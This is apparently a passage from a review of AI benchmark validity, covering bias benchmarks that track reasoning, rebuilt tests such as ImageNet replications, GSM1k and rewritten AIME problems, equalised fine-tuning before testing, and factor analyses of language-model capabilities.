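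The bias benchmarks come closer to that design, because several of them give separate scores for race and gender. If they measured racial bias and gender bias, two benchmarks' gender scores should agree better than one benchmark's gender and race scores. Instead, scores from the same benchmark for different groups had an average correlation 0.72 higher than scores from different benchmarks for the same group. Models might treat race and gender alike, but that would only explain why scores within a benchmark agree, not why two benchmarks disagree about gender. The result resembles that of the rats in the activity wheel, and it is the study's best evidence that a benchmark's design can affect its scores more than its subject does.

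BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, shows how a test can measure something other than what its builders intended. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that picks John may hold a stereotype, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The difference in average correlation strength was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. They had reason to expect this because Burnell and colleagues' factor analysis had grouped BBQ with reasoning.

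The fairness part of DecodingTrust has a similar problem with knowledge (a difference of 0.14). It asks whether a person of a given race, gender, age and education earns more than $50,000. A model that knows about real income gaps may reproduce them in its answers and get a worse fairness score. The over-refusal part of OR-Bench passed the same check easily, since its correlations with other over-refusal tests were at least 0.52 stronger than those with reasoning, knowledge or comprehension tests.

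According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ-accuracy was the only bias benchmark in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. If a new model scores higher on it, the cause may be better reasoning, but readers could easily mistake the gain for a reduction in bias.

### Different questions for the same use

Tests might agree better if they concerned the same narrow task rather than sharing a broad label such as "reasoning". *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) examined this with a search tool that takes a description of a task in ordinary words and finds relevant questions among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites. For tasks that already had a dedicated benchmark, the researchers ranked eight models twice, once on that benchmark and once on the questions the tool found. They kept only tasks for which human annotators rated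 the tool's questions at least partially relevant on average.

To measure how much disagreement came from having few questions, they also drew small random samples from the dedicated benchmark and compared the ranking on each sample with the ranking on the whole benchmark. This control is close to what Campbell and Fiske call reliability, agreement between two very similar measurements, while the agreement between different sources of questions is closer to validity.

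For some tasks, the two sources agreed nearly as well as the control allowed. For others, Kendall's τ between them was near zero or negative, even though small samples of the dedicated benchmark mostly reproduced its ranking. Models near the top of a multiple-choice test on Hinduism could fall almost to the bottom when they had to choose how a text about Hinduism continues. For "solving puzzles", models had to count colored objects in a row in one benchmark, while another included a request for help from someone new to crosswords. Diddee and colleagues attribute such reversals to changes in scoring, different ideas of the skill, and the difference between recalling knowledge and applying it.

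All eight models were open models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters, so range restriction probably lowered the agreement. But agreement stayed high in the control, which used the same eight models, so random error does not explain the reversals. Annotators also agreed poorly on which questions were relevant, with a Fleiss's κ of 0.29 for these tasks (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). If people who work on language models disagree about which questions test a skill, benchmark builders probably do too.

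### One general ability, loose concepts or a shared method

A general ability that lifts all scores would explain why capability tests agree so well across concepts. Desai and colleagues did not remove this general factor from their data, which they list as a limitation. The factor is important because their models vary widely. Suppose that among similar models the general part of a score has a variance of 0.3, the specific ability 0.2, and everything else 0.5. Tests of the same ability then have a correlation of 0.50, and tests of different abilities 0.30. In a group where the variance of general ability is four times as large, the correlations are 1.4/1.9 = 0.74 and 1.2/1.9 = 0.63. The gap between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.11, although the specific abilities are as distinct as before.

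Even so, a general factor would only narrow the gap between same-ability and different-ability correlations, and Desai and colleagues found no gap. HELM's labels probably explain part of this result. Its *reasoning* category covered school word problems, law-school logic puzzles, filling in missing data and matching database records, which may have little in common beyond the label. Researchers also have no agreed figure for how strongly reasoning and knowledge should correlate. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that they need a theory of how abilities relate before they can judge such correlations. Without one, a high correlation could mean either that the tests fail to separate two abilities or that the abilities are closely related.

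Tests that correlate highly can still differ in useful ways. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 12 benchmarks on 96 configurations of leading models, counting each effort setting of a model separately. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. These four correlated almost as strongly with academic tests as with each other, and the average correlation over all pairs was 0.79. But when Zhu predicted scores on each of the four from the other 11 benchmarks, summarizing those 11 with three dimensions worked better than using a single general score. The improvement was small (0.037 in squared error, with scores scaled to a variance of 1), and the single score did better when Zhu used methods based on decision trees. This is modest evidence against treating all the tests as interchangeable.

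Loose concepts explain the disagreement between safety tests more convincingly. Campbell and Fiske say that when two measures of a trait disagree, both may be bad, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. Desai and colleagues take the last possibility seriously and don't treat low correlations as proof of poor construction. They compare such concepts to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not go together. Their item-level analysis assumes that each benchmark measures roughly one dimension, but this is doubtful even for a narrow test of refusal. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports that on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, models from different families that refuse equally well overall still differ on a handful of items.

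Capability tests could also agree because they share a method, and comparing scoring formats would not reveal this. Desai and colleagues gave all the tests as single prompts without worked examples, and limited answers to 5 tokens (words or pieces of words) on multiple-choice questions and 10 on most other short ones. A model that is good at giving a bare answer in the required form would score higher on tests of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension alike. The researchers reduced this problem by dropping the four format-sensitive benchmarks and collecting new answers to replace unusable ones. But any remaining effect would look the same as general ability in the results, as the effects of answer sheets and motivation could have in the tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge.

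## Experiments that rebuild the test or equalise preparation

Correlating existing scores alone can't separate the possible causes of agreement, such as model size, practice at a test's format and familiarity with its questions. Experiments can separate some of them. Writing new questions for an old test removes the effect of familiarity with the original ones, and giving every model the same training beforehand reduces differences in practice.

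### New pictures for ImageNet

For almost ten years, researchers developed image-recognition programs against the same test pictures in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Many suspected that scores were rising partly because the programs had adapted to those pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt both tests, using 2,000 new pictures from the collection behind CIFAR-10 and 10,000 from Flickr, the photo site behind ImageNet. For ImageNet, paid online workers looked at grids of 48 candidates and selected those that showed a given object. The team then matched the new ImageNet set to the old one by how often workers selected each picture.

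Every model scored lower, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order hardly changed. On ImageNet, the leader fell to third, the fourth-placed model rose to first, and AlexNet, a famous early network, stayed 64th. The better models tended to lose less, with each additional point on the old test corresponding to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If adaptation to the old tests had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, because their builders had the most opportunity to adapt.

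The new pictures were probably just harder. Recht and colleagues built two other versions of the new ImageNet test from the same correctly labelled candidates. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original with pictures matched on how often workers selected them, 3.2 below with pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 above with the most-selected pictures. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was also biased. With only about ten workers per picture, the selection frequencies were rough estimates, and matching on them let in pictures that were harder than they seemed. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 points of the drop, which they put at 11.7, remained unexplained.

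A simple model shows how harder pictures can lower every score without changing the order. Let each program have a skill s, let the difficulty of the pictures follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let the chance of a right answer be Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy on the whole test is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

With σ = 1 and μ = 0, programs with skills of 1.5 and 1.0 score 86% and 76%. If μ rises to 0.5, they score 76% and 64%. The order stays the same and the weaker program loses more accuracy, as in the real data. This is nearly the Rasch model, so a single ability would produce these results, but they don't prove that one exists. Recht and colleagues warn against treating the model as the true explanation. Their programs also spanned a decade of progress, which makes a stable order easier to obtain.

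### New questions for language models

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 similar problems without help from language models, and matched the new test, GSM1k, to GSM8K on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new test was probably no harder.

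The changes in score ranged from a loss of 8.0 points to a gain of 3.8, and the leading models hardly changed. The published scores for all 63 models give a Spearman correlation of 0.99 between the two tests. The correlation is 0.95 for the 28 models that scored above 70% on GSM8K, and 0.81 for the 17 that scored between 70% and 83%. This is range restriction again. When models' scores are close together, sampling error affects their ranking more, and a model that gets 77% of the new problems right has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Math-Shepherd, a model trained specifically on mathematics, fell from 12th to 20th, which is too large a change to be noise alone.

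Later models have to be tested on harder problems. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated the rewriting of problems and used the new versions to test 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. A language model turns each problem into a template with blanks, a generator that fills them and a program that computes the answer. If the original says that Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob, new versions change the names and numbers but still require subtraction. Experts checked and accepted all 220 rewritten problems for the three harder tests.

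| Test | Original score | Score on new versions | Change | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 | 0.71 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 | 0.88 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 | 0.81 |

Cheng and colleagues attribute the drops on AIME to the models' familiarity with the problems. Beyond-AIME is at least as hard but much less widely used, and scores on it barely fell after the same rewriting. Scores fell twice as much on AIME 2024, which had been public for a year longer, as on AIME 2025. The pattern persisted when two other language models did the rewriting. This is good evidence, although contest authors choose numbers that make a solution neat, and new numbers could spoil that more often in one year's problems than in another's. The researchers propose a decisive test in which they would rewrite a problem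 set published after all the models finished training. If familiarity explains the drops, scores on that set should not fall.

The size of the drop in scores is a poor guide to how much the ranking changes. GSM8K scores barely moved, but its ρ is the lowest of the four because nearly all the models are close to the ceiling. AIME 2024 scores fell by 14 points, and with only 16 models its ρ of 0.81 is indistinguishable from Beyond-AIME's 0.87. Eleven of the 100 Beyond-AIME items also repeat the original problem, which raises its agreement slightly. An advantage that lifts every model by a similar amount therefore leaves the ranking mostly intact, but individual models can still move a long way. GLM-4.6 went from joint fourth to twelfth on AIME 2024, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points.

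Other rebuilt tests produced similar results, but the evidence is weaker. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) finds that rewording benchmark questions lowers scores but largely preserves the order of the models. *YourBench* (2025) describes automatically generated replacements for seven subjects in MMLU. The old and new versions ranked the models identically when scores were averaged over subjects, but scores for single subjects had a ρ of only 0.30. The identical ranking is based on seven data points, although the experiment had eight models.

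In software engineering, researchers have collected new bug reports to replace those in SWE-bench, a test in which AI agents repair real programs. Leading systems in early 2025 solved over 60% of the tasks in its most-used version. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that, on newer bug reports, the best combination of agent and model solved 22.96% of those from the original software projects and 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the latter were generally simpler. These results suggest some adaptation to the original projects, but the newer reports may also be harder. In *SWE-rebench* (2025), another collection of new tasks, DeepSeek's models led other open models on both old and new tasks.

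Rebuilt tests mostly rule out only one rival explanation, that models rank as they do because some have memorised the questions. A new arithmetic test with the same format and kind of problem is close to a repetition of the old one, so agreement between the two is evidence of reliability more than of convergent validity.

### The same training before every test

Models can also differ in how much practice they got at a type of task during training, even if none has seen the actual questions. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) try to remove this difference by giving every model the same practice. They use 61 open models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, on subjects from grammar to medicine.

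For each benchmark, the researchers fine-tuned every model, continuing its training on that benchmark's training examples. They went through the examples five times at each of three learning rates, which control how strongly each example changes the model. To save memory, they trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. They kept the version that did best on separate validation questions and gave it the real test. This produced 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models.

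With fine-tuning, the average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and τ increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% after it. The largest gain was for Natural Questions Open, a test of factual questions without answer options, whose average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

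Fine-tuning also made each model's scores easier to summarise with a single number. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures the most variation between models, then the combination that captures the most of what remains, and so on. If the first component captured all the variation, one number per model would be enough to reconstruct all 24 scores. After fine-tuning, its share rose from 70% to 86% across all the models, and from 74% to 93% within the Qwen family. If fine-tuning only removed variance outside the first component, the rise across all models would mean that it removed 1 − 0.70/0.86, or about 19%, of the original total.

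Tests of different abilities also came to agree more. Averaged over the six subject categories, τ rose from 0.61 to 0.79 within a category and from 0.56 to 0.75 between categories. Equal training therefore strengthened the evidence for something general, but did little to separate mathematical ability from, for example, medical knowledge.

### What the rise in agreement shows

The increase is what we would expect if the benchmarks measure a real common factor. Suppose each score depends partly on a factor that matters on every benchmark and partly on practice for that particular benchmark. Removing the differences in practice would then make the rankings more similar. If there were no common factor, the rankings would be unrelated even after those differences were removed. A weaker form of preparation should also have a smaller effect, and it did. With five worked examples in the prompt and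 no fine-tuning, τ averaged 0.61.

Random error does not explain the result, because τ rose from 0.51 to 0.80 on the ten benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions. The choice of benchmarks may have raised τ a little, because the researchers excluded five on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning. The 0.76 therefore applies to benchmarks where this kind of training works.

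A more serious possibility is that fine-tuning creates the common quantity. The tuned scores might all depend on how readily a model learns from a few thousand examples, which need not affect what it can do beforehand. Zhang and colleagues checked this by measuring perplexity, or how badly a model predicts ordinary text, before any fine-tuning. They used encyclopedia articles, technical questions and scientific abstracts from 2025 that the models could not have seen in training. For base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the benchmark rankings after it with an average τ of 0.78, compared with 0.51 for instruction-tuned models. So the ranking of the base models, at least, was largely in place before fine-tuning.

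Much of that order is due to model size. The largest model has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the first component rises with the amount of computation used in a model's original training. Among models of similar size, agreement is much lower.

| Parameters | Average τ without fine-tuning | Average τ with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
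| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Fine-tuning raised τ in every group, so size is not the whole explanation. But at a τ of 0.28, two benchmarks still order 36% of model pairs differently. Within the Pythia family, whose members had the same amount of training text but range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, τ rose from 0.25 to 0.88. Within the Yi family, whose members needed similar amounts of computation, it rose only from 0.25 to 0.30.

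Fine-tuning also changes what the test measures. Zhang and colleagues say they are comparing potential, meaning what a model can achieve after adaptation. On Natural Questions Open, Qwen1.5-14B ranks about 50th of the 61 models as released and about 14th after fine-tuning. The rank after fine-tuning matters more to someone who plans to adapt the model. For someone who uses it as released, the test should include differences in preparation, because they affect the performance that user gets.

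Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, prepare models differently, using reinforcement learning on one solved example and then on the test questions without their answers. For each test question, the model produces many answers, and the training rewards those that match the most common one. This brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, much closer together, so the rise in agreement doesn't depend on one fine-tuning recipe. Models did almost equally well on a half of the questions that the researchers had kept out of the training, which suggests that practice on the test questions did not inflate the scores much.

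Wang and Heckel also compared a base model with versions that other teams had trained further for mathematical reasoning. Those versions had led it by an average of 27 points, and the lead almost vanished once every model had the same preparation. Versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's answers, still stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task, but the result doesn't establish that. Several of the other teams had also used reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the preparation may have taught the base model what their versions had already learned. Equalising would then erase a difference in ability that was real before the preparation.

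The same training also helps some models more than others, and its effect depends on the dataset used. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on four different sets of worked solutions, its accuracy on a 500-problem mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. With their own method, changing the solved example changed accuracy by less than one point.

Together, the experiments support the potential reading. Open models of very different sizes share a general capacity to do well after preparation, and that capacity largely follows the amount of computation used to train them. The evidence that it exists before fine-tuning is good for base models and weak for instruction-tuned ones. The experiments don't show that scores without fine-tuning measure this capacity accurately, or that it consists of separate abilities such as reasoning and knowledge.

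It is also unclear how far the result extends to the leading models. Fine-tuning requires access that most companies with closed models don't give to outsiders, so researchers can't check whether equal preparation would make benchmarks agree about Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The low agreement among open models of similar size is a reason not to expect much agreement here either. Rebuilt tests need only a model's answers, so they are more practical for closed models.

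## Whether the same latent factors appear in different test suites

Giving every model the same training made their rankings on different benchmarks more alike, as we would expect if the benchmarks drew on a shared general capacity. Researchers can also look for such a capacity by applying factor analysis to ordinary scores, without retraining the models. If the resulting factors are properties of the models, they should reappear in other test suites. One large general factor reappears in almost every suite, but the smaller factors mostly do not. The large factor could also have causes other than a single ability.

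The method of extracting latent factors came from psychology. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) extracted three factors from results on HELM. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reported a strong general factor, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors in a larger suite. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) and a thesis by Kearns all used the Open LLM Leaderboard. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and work by Zhu include the leading commercial models.

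| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Factors | Share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Exploratory | 3 | 33%, after rotation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% of all variance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Exploratory | 8 | – |
| *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* | Over 1,500 | 6 | Causal model | 3, in a chain | – |
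| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Up to 39 | Principal components | 1, and a borderline second | About half of all variance |
| Kearns | A large sample | Parts of BIG-Bench Hard | Exploratory | 1 dominant | 72% of shared variance |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | Confirmatory | 1 general, 6 specific | – |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Exploratory | 1 | 75% of all variance |
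| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Exploratory | 1 | 74.5% of shared variance |

Some of the percentages are shares of all the variation in scores, while others are shares of only the variation that the tests have in common. Burnell and colleagues also rotated their factors, which means re-expressing them so that each test depends mainly on one. This is legitimate because many sets of factors reproduce the same correlations equally well, but it divides up variation that one general factor could have covered.

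The average correlation allows a fairer comparison. If p tests have an average correlation of r, their first principal component accounts for at least (1 + (p − 1)r)/p of the total variance. The 27 tasks in the 2023 study had an average correlation of 0.56, so this minimum is (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or 58%. The 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used had an average correlation of 0.73, which gives a minimum of 75%. A report of three factors and a report of one can therefore describe fairly similar data.

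### The studies of 2023 and 2024

Burnell and colleagues analysed 27 of HELM's 34 tasks, leaving out a near-duplicate, tasks with missing scores and tasks with no clear cognitive basis. The models they studied date from 2020 to early 2023, the time of GPT-3 and its first successors, so the results don't cover current models. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances a solution's fit against the number of factors it needs. The three-factor solution fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, where researchers usually want 0.95. A Bayesian analysis gave nearly the same factors, but it used the same 29 models, so the agreement is better evidence for the calculation than for the factors themselves.

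The best evidence that these factors were distinct is that instruction training correlated with them in opposite directions, which would not happen if both measured a single ability. Instruction-trained models scored higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50), which was based on tests of predicting ordinary text.

The reasoning factor is fragile because it depends heavily on two models. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, no other model scored above 1.04, and those two account for about 78% of the variation in the factor scores. Any tasks that only these two models could do would have ended up on the same factor, whether or not the tasks required the same skill.

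Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face in March 2024 and removed near-copies, which left 591. From a theory of human intelligence, they predicted a general factor with four narrower abilities below it: fluid reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. This statistical model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. The correlations suggest that this happened because the tests did not group as predicted. HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a scene continues, was supposed to measure fluid reasoning along with the arithmetic test GSM8K, but it correlated 0.58 with GSM8K and 0.95 with Winogrande, a supposed reading test.

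After seeing this, they fitted a model with a general factor, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading combined, and allowances for three pairs of very similar tests. It fitted well, but they had adjusted it to the same data. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. This share may be high partly because nine of the 12 tests consisted of questions from the same benchmark, MMLU. Scores on the general factor had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the AI models' number of parameters.

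### Larger suites and larger samples

Maimon and colleagues tested 60 instruction-trained models on 44 tasks and identified eight factors, with names such as "general language understanding", "long-document comprehension" and "precision and fidelity". The factors were stable within this dataset. Removing 30% of the models rotated each factor by less than 14 degrees, and removing a task rotated it by at most 2.4 degrees. However, each reduced sample kept most of the original models, so patterns that arose by chance could also persist. One factor, for social and ethical judgment, has no loading above 0.38.

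The factors described newer models less well. When the researchers fitted them on 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of later ones, the average squared error was 0.32 to 0.42, compared with 0.10 for the earlier models. An error three or four times as large is weak support for their conclusion that the skill space is largely stable over time.

Hardy and colleagues used answers to individual questions to compare six possible structures, ranging from six unrelated abilities, one for each benchmark, to a single general ability. They adopted a bifactor model, which has one general factor and six unrelated specific ones. It fitted the correlations better than the single-ability model (an RMSEA, which measures error, of 0.05 instead of 0.06) and predicted held-back answers better (an AUC of 0.95 instead of 0.90).

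The comparison also shows that a good fit can be misleading. The most flexible structure, in which the specific factors could correlate, had the lowest error (0.04) but an AUC of only 0.77 on the held-back answers. A structure with six unrelated abilities and no general factor reached an AUC of 0.95. The evidence for a general factor therefore comes from the correlations between benchmarks, which that structure fitted worst, with an error of 0.09. Under every structure, some questions remained more closely related than the factors could explain.

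In Kearns's data, the dominant factor tracked the number of parameters. According to Zhu, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns subtracted from every score the part that a fitted scaling law predicted from model size. Model size explains a quarter of the average correlation in this sample. The rest could still come from other things that good developers do for every skill at once, such as using more and better training text. Kearns also proposes a model with no dominant factor, in which size influences several capabilities and these influence the scores.

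*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities* also estimates which factors cause which. Many entries on the leaderboard are modified versions of the same base model, so it controls for the base model first. It finds a causal chain of three factors, from general problem-solving through instruction-following to mathematical reasoning. This structure differs from both the bifactor model and the one with size at the bottom. Because all three come from the same leaderboard, their agreement that some general factor exists is weaker evidence for it, and their disagreement about the rest of the structure is harder to attribute to the choice of tests.

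Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to the scores behind its capability index. The first component had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second explained barely more variance than it would in random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". It seems to reflect one company's priorities more than an ability, and it would probably not appear in a suite without office tasks or a sample without Claude.

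Sharma, Nadela and Matteson applied factor analysis to a single exam in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*. They gave 29 models 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers eight subject areas, and concluded that the exam measures one general factor, mainly because a statistic called omega was 0.998. That figure is weak evidence because they calculated it from a model that already assumed one factor, and with 428 questions the formula gives 0.98 even if the factor explains only 9% of each question's variance. Their better evidence is that, after they subtracted the general factor, questions from the same subject were no more alike than questions from different subjects.

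### Hypotheses fixed in advance

Most of these researchers chose their structure after looking at the scores. Zhu instead wrote down hypotheses and thresholds before analysing a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The main question was whether the four benchmarks of paid work and tool use, which Zhu calls "economic", measure anything the other eight do not.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
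|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of shared variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| That factor tracks release date | Date explains at least 30% of it, and more than of any other factor | 50.5% | Yes |
| Adjusting for date shrinks its share | By at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | A retained factor on which all four load at least 0.40 | None retained | No |
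| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Interval above zero, and gains on most of the four | Gain of 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | Yes |

Zhu adjusted for release date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against date and repeating the factor analysis on the residuals. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no fall and with one twice as large. The result also depends on whether each effort setting counts as a separate model. With one entry per model, there were 89 entries, and the share fell by 24.1 points from 90.2%.

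Zhu based the 15-point threshold on a misreading of Kearns's thesis and kept it after discovering the mistake. File records show that Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before downloading the data, but the public deposit came later. This is weaker protection than prior registration, although it is a good sign that Zhu reported missing a threshold by 0.1 points.

The search for an economic factor used parallel analysis. Each component has an eigenvalue, which is the variance it accounts for, where 1 equals the variance of a single test. Parallel analysis keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds a limit that random numbers in a table of the same size would rarely exceed. Before the date adjustment, the first eigenvalue was 9.53 against a limit of 1.79, and the second was 0.91 against 1.57. After the adjustment, still only one component passed, so the analysis found no separate factor for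 economic work.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one. So did a general-knowledge test that penalises wrong answers (loading 0.69) and Terminal-Bench Hard (0.82), a set of command-line tasks. The original plan counted Terminal-Bench Hard as economic, but the published analysis groups it with scientific coding. The factor may therefore reflect performance on long tasks with tools, or something broader.

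The structural and predictive tests disagree because a second factor must be large for the structural test to distinguish it from noise among 96 models, while the predictive test can detect a small, consistent improvement. Using several factors improved prediction slightly more on the eight other benchmarks (0.048 on average) than on the economic ones. The suite therefore contains more than one dimension, but the extra dimensions do not correspond to the economic label.

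The first factor alone explained only 11% of the variation in held-out economic scores, whereas a plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77%. This weakens the evidence that the factor is predictive, because a factor that dominates the suite should predict about as well as the average. The first factor's weights may be unstable, since Zhu notes that the data only weakly determined the leading direction.

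### Why the number of factors varies

The number of factors in Zhu's data depends heavily on the rule used to count them. Parallel analysis keeps one, as does Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. A rule that adds components until they cover 85% of the variance would keep two, because (9.53 + 0.91)/12 is 87%. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises complexity, selected four. Maimon and colleagues combined Kaiser's rule with the 85% threshold. Kaiser's rule is very lenient with a table the size of theirs, since random numbers for 60 models on 44 tests would give well over a dozen eigenvalues above 1.

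The factors also depend on which models are tested. A wide range of strong and weak models enlarges the general factor, for the same reason that it raises correlations between rankings. The language-modelling factor found in 2023 depended on having models both with and without instruction training in the sample. All 60 models in the later study had instruction training, so this contrast had largely disappeared.

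Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor has weakened over time. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 on, when companies began to sell models specialised in reasoning. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is too weak to support it. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that four models cannot confirm a second factor.

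A factor can appear only if several tests in the suite depend on it. HELM had a group of text-prediction tests and Epoch AI's collection had several office tasks, and each group produced a factor that other suites lack. Adding a few more tests of one kind could create a new factor even if the models stayed the same.

### A general factor without a general ability

Positive correlations between tests do not require a general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed this out in 1916 with what is now called the sampling model. In this model, the mind consists of a great many unrelated elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Suppose there are N elements, each varies independently between test-takers with a variance of 1, and a score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. A test that uses a fraction pᵢ of the elements has a variance of Npᵢ. Two tests have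 on average Npᵢpⱼ elements in common, and this is their covariance. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives their correlation:

rᵢⱼ = Npᵢpⱼ / √(Npᵢ × Npⱼ) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ.

A single factor with loadings √pᵢ produces exactly the same correlations. With 1,000 elements, tests that use 810, 640 and 490 of them would have correlations of about 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the same as tests that depend on one ability with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Factor analysis cannot distinguish the two cases. In a language model, the elements might be the many facts and procedures it learns in training, and the general factor would then reflect only how many of them it has learned. Krakauer calls the statistical pattern psychometric g and a cause behind it psychological g, and notes that Thomson's theory includes the pattern but not the cause.

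A time trend can have the same effect. Suppose release date explains 75% of the variance in each of 12 tests, and the remaining 25% is uncorrelated between tests. Any two tests then have a correlation of 0.75, and the first component explains (1 + 11 × 0.75)/12, or 77%, of the total variance. This is close to the 79% in Zhu's data before adjustment. Removing the trend reduces the correlations in this example to zero.

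If release date explained half the variance of each benchmark in the real data, the average correlation of 0.79 would fall to (0.79 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.58 among models released on the same date. So something besides release date makes the tests agree. However, adjusting for date removes real progress along with everything else that changed over time, and it does not remove differences in size or spending between models released in the same month.

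Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers must work on each ability separately, but they work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. The time-trend example is a simple version of the contingent world. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's attention to computer tasks did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The evidence is indeed slight, because the Claudiness component barely stands out from noise.

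Narrow tests could distinguish Thomson's model from one with a single ability. If each test used only 4% of the elements, Thomson's model predicts a correlation of just 0.04 between tests, whereas narrow tests of a single ability could still correlate strongly. Ordinary benchmarks are too broad to check this because they pool hundreds of varied questions. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and checking whether it follows the general dimension. This is difficult for outsiders because they do not know what the models were trained on.

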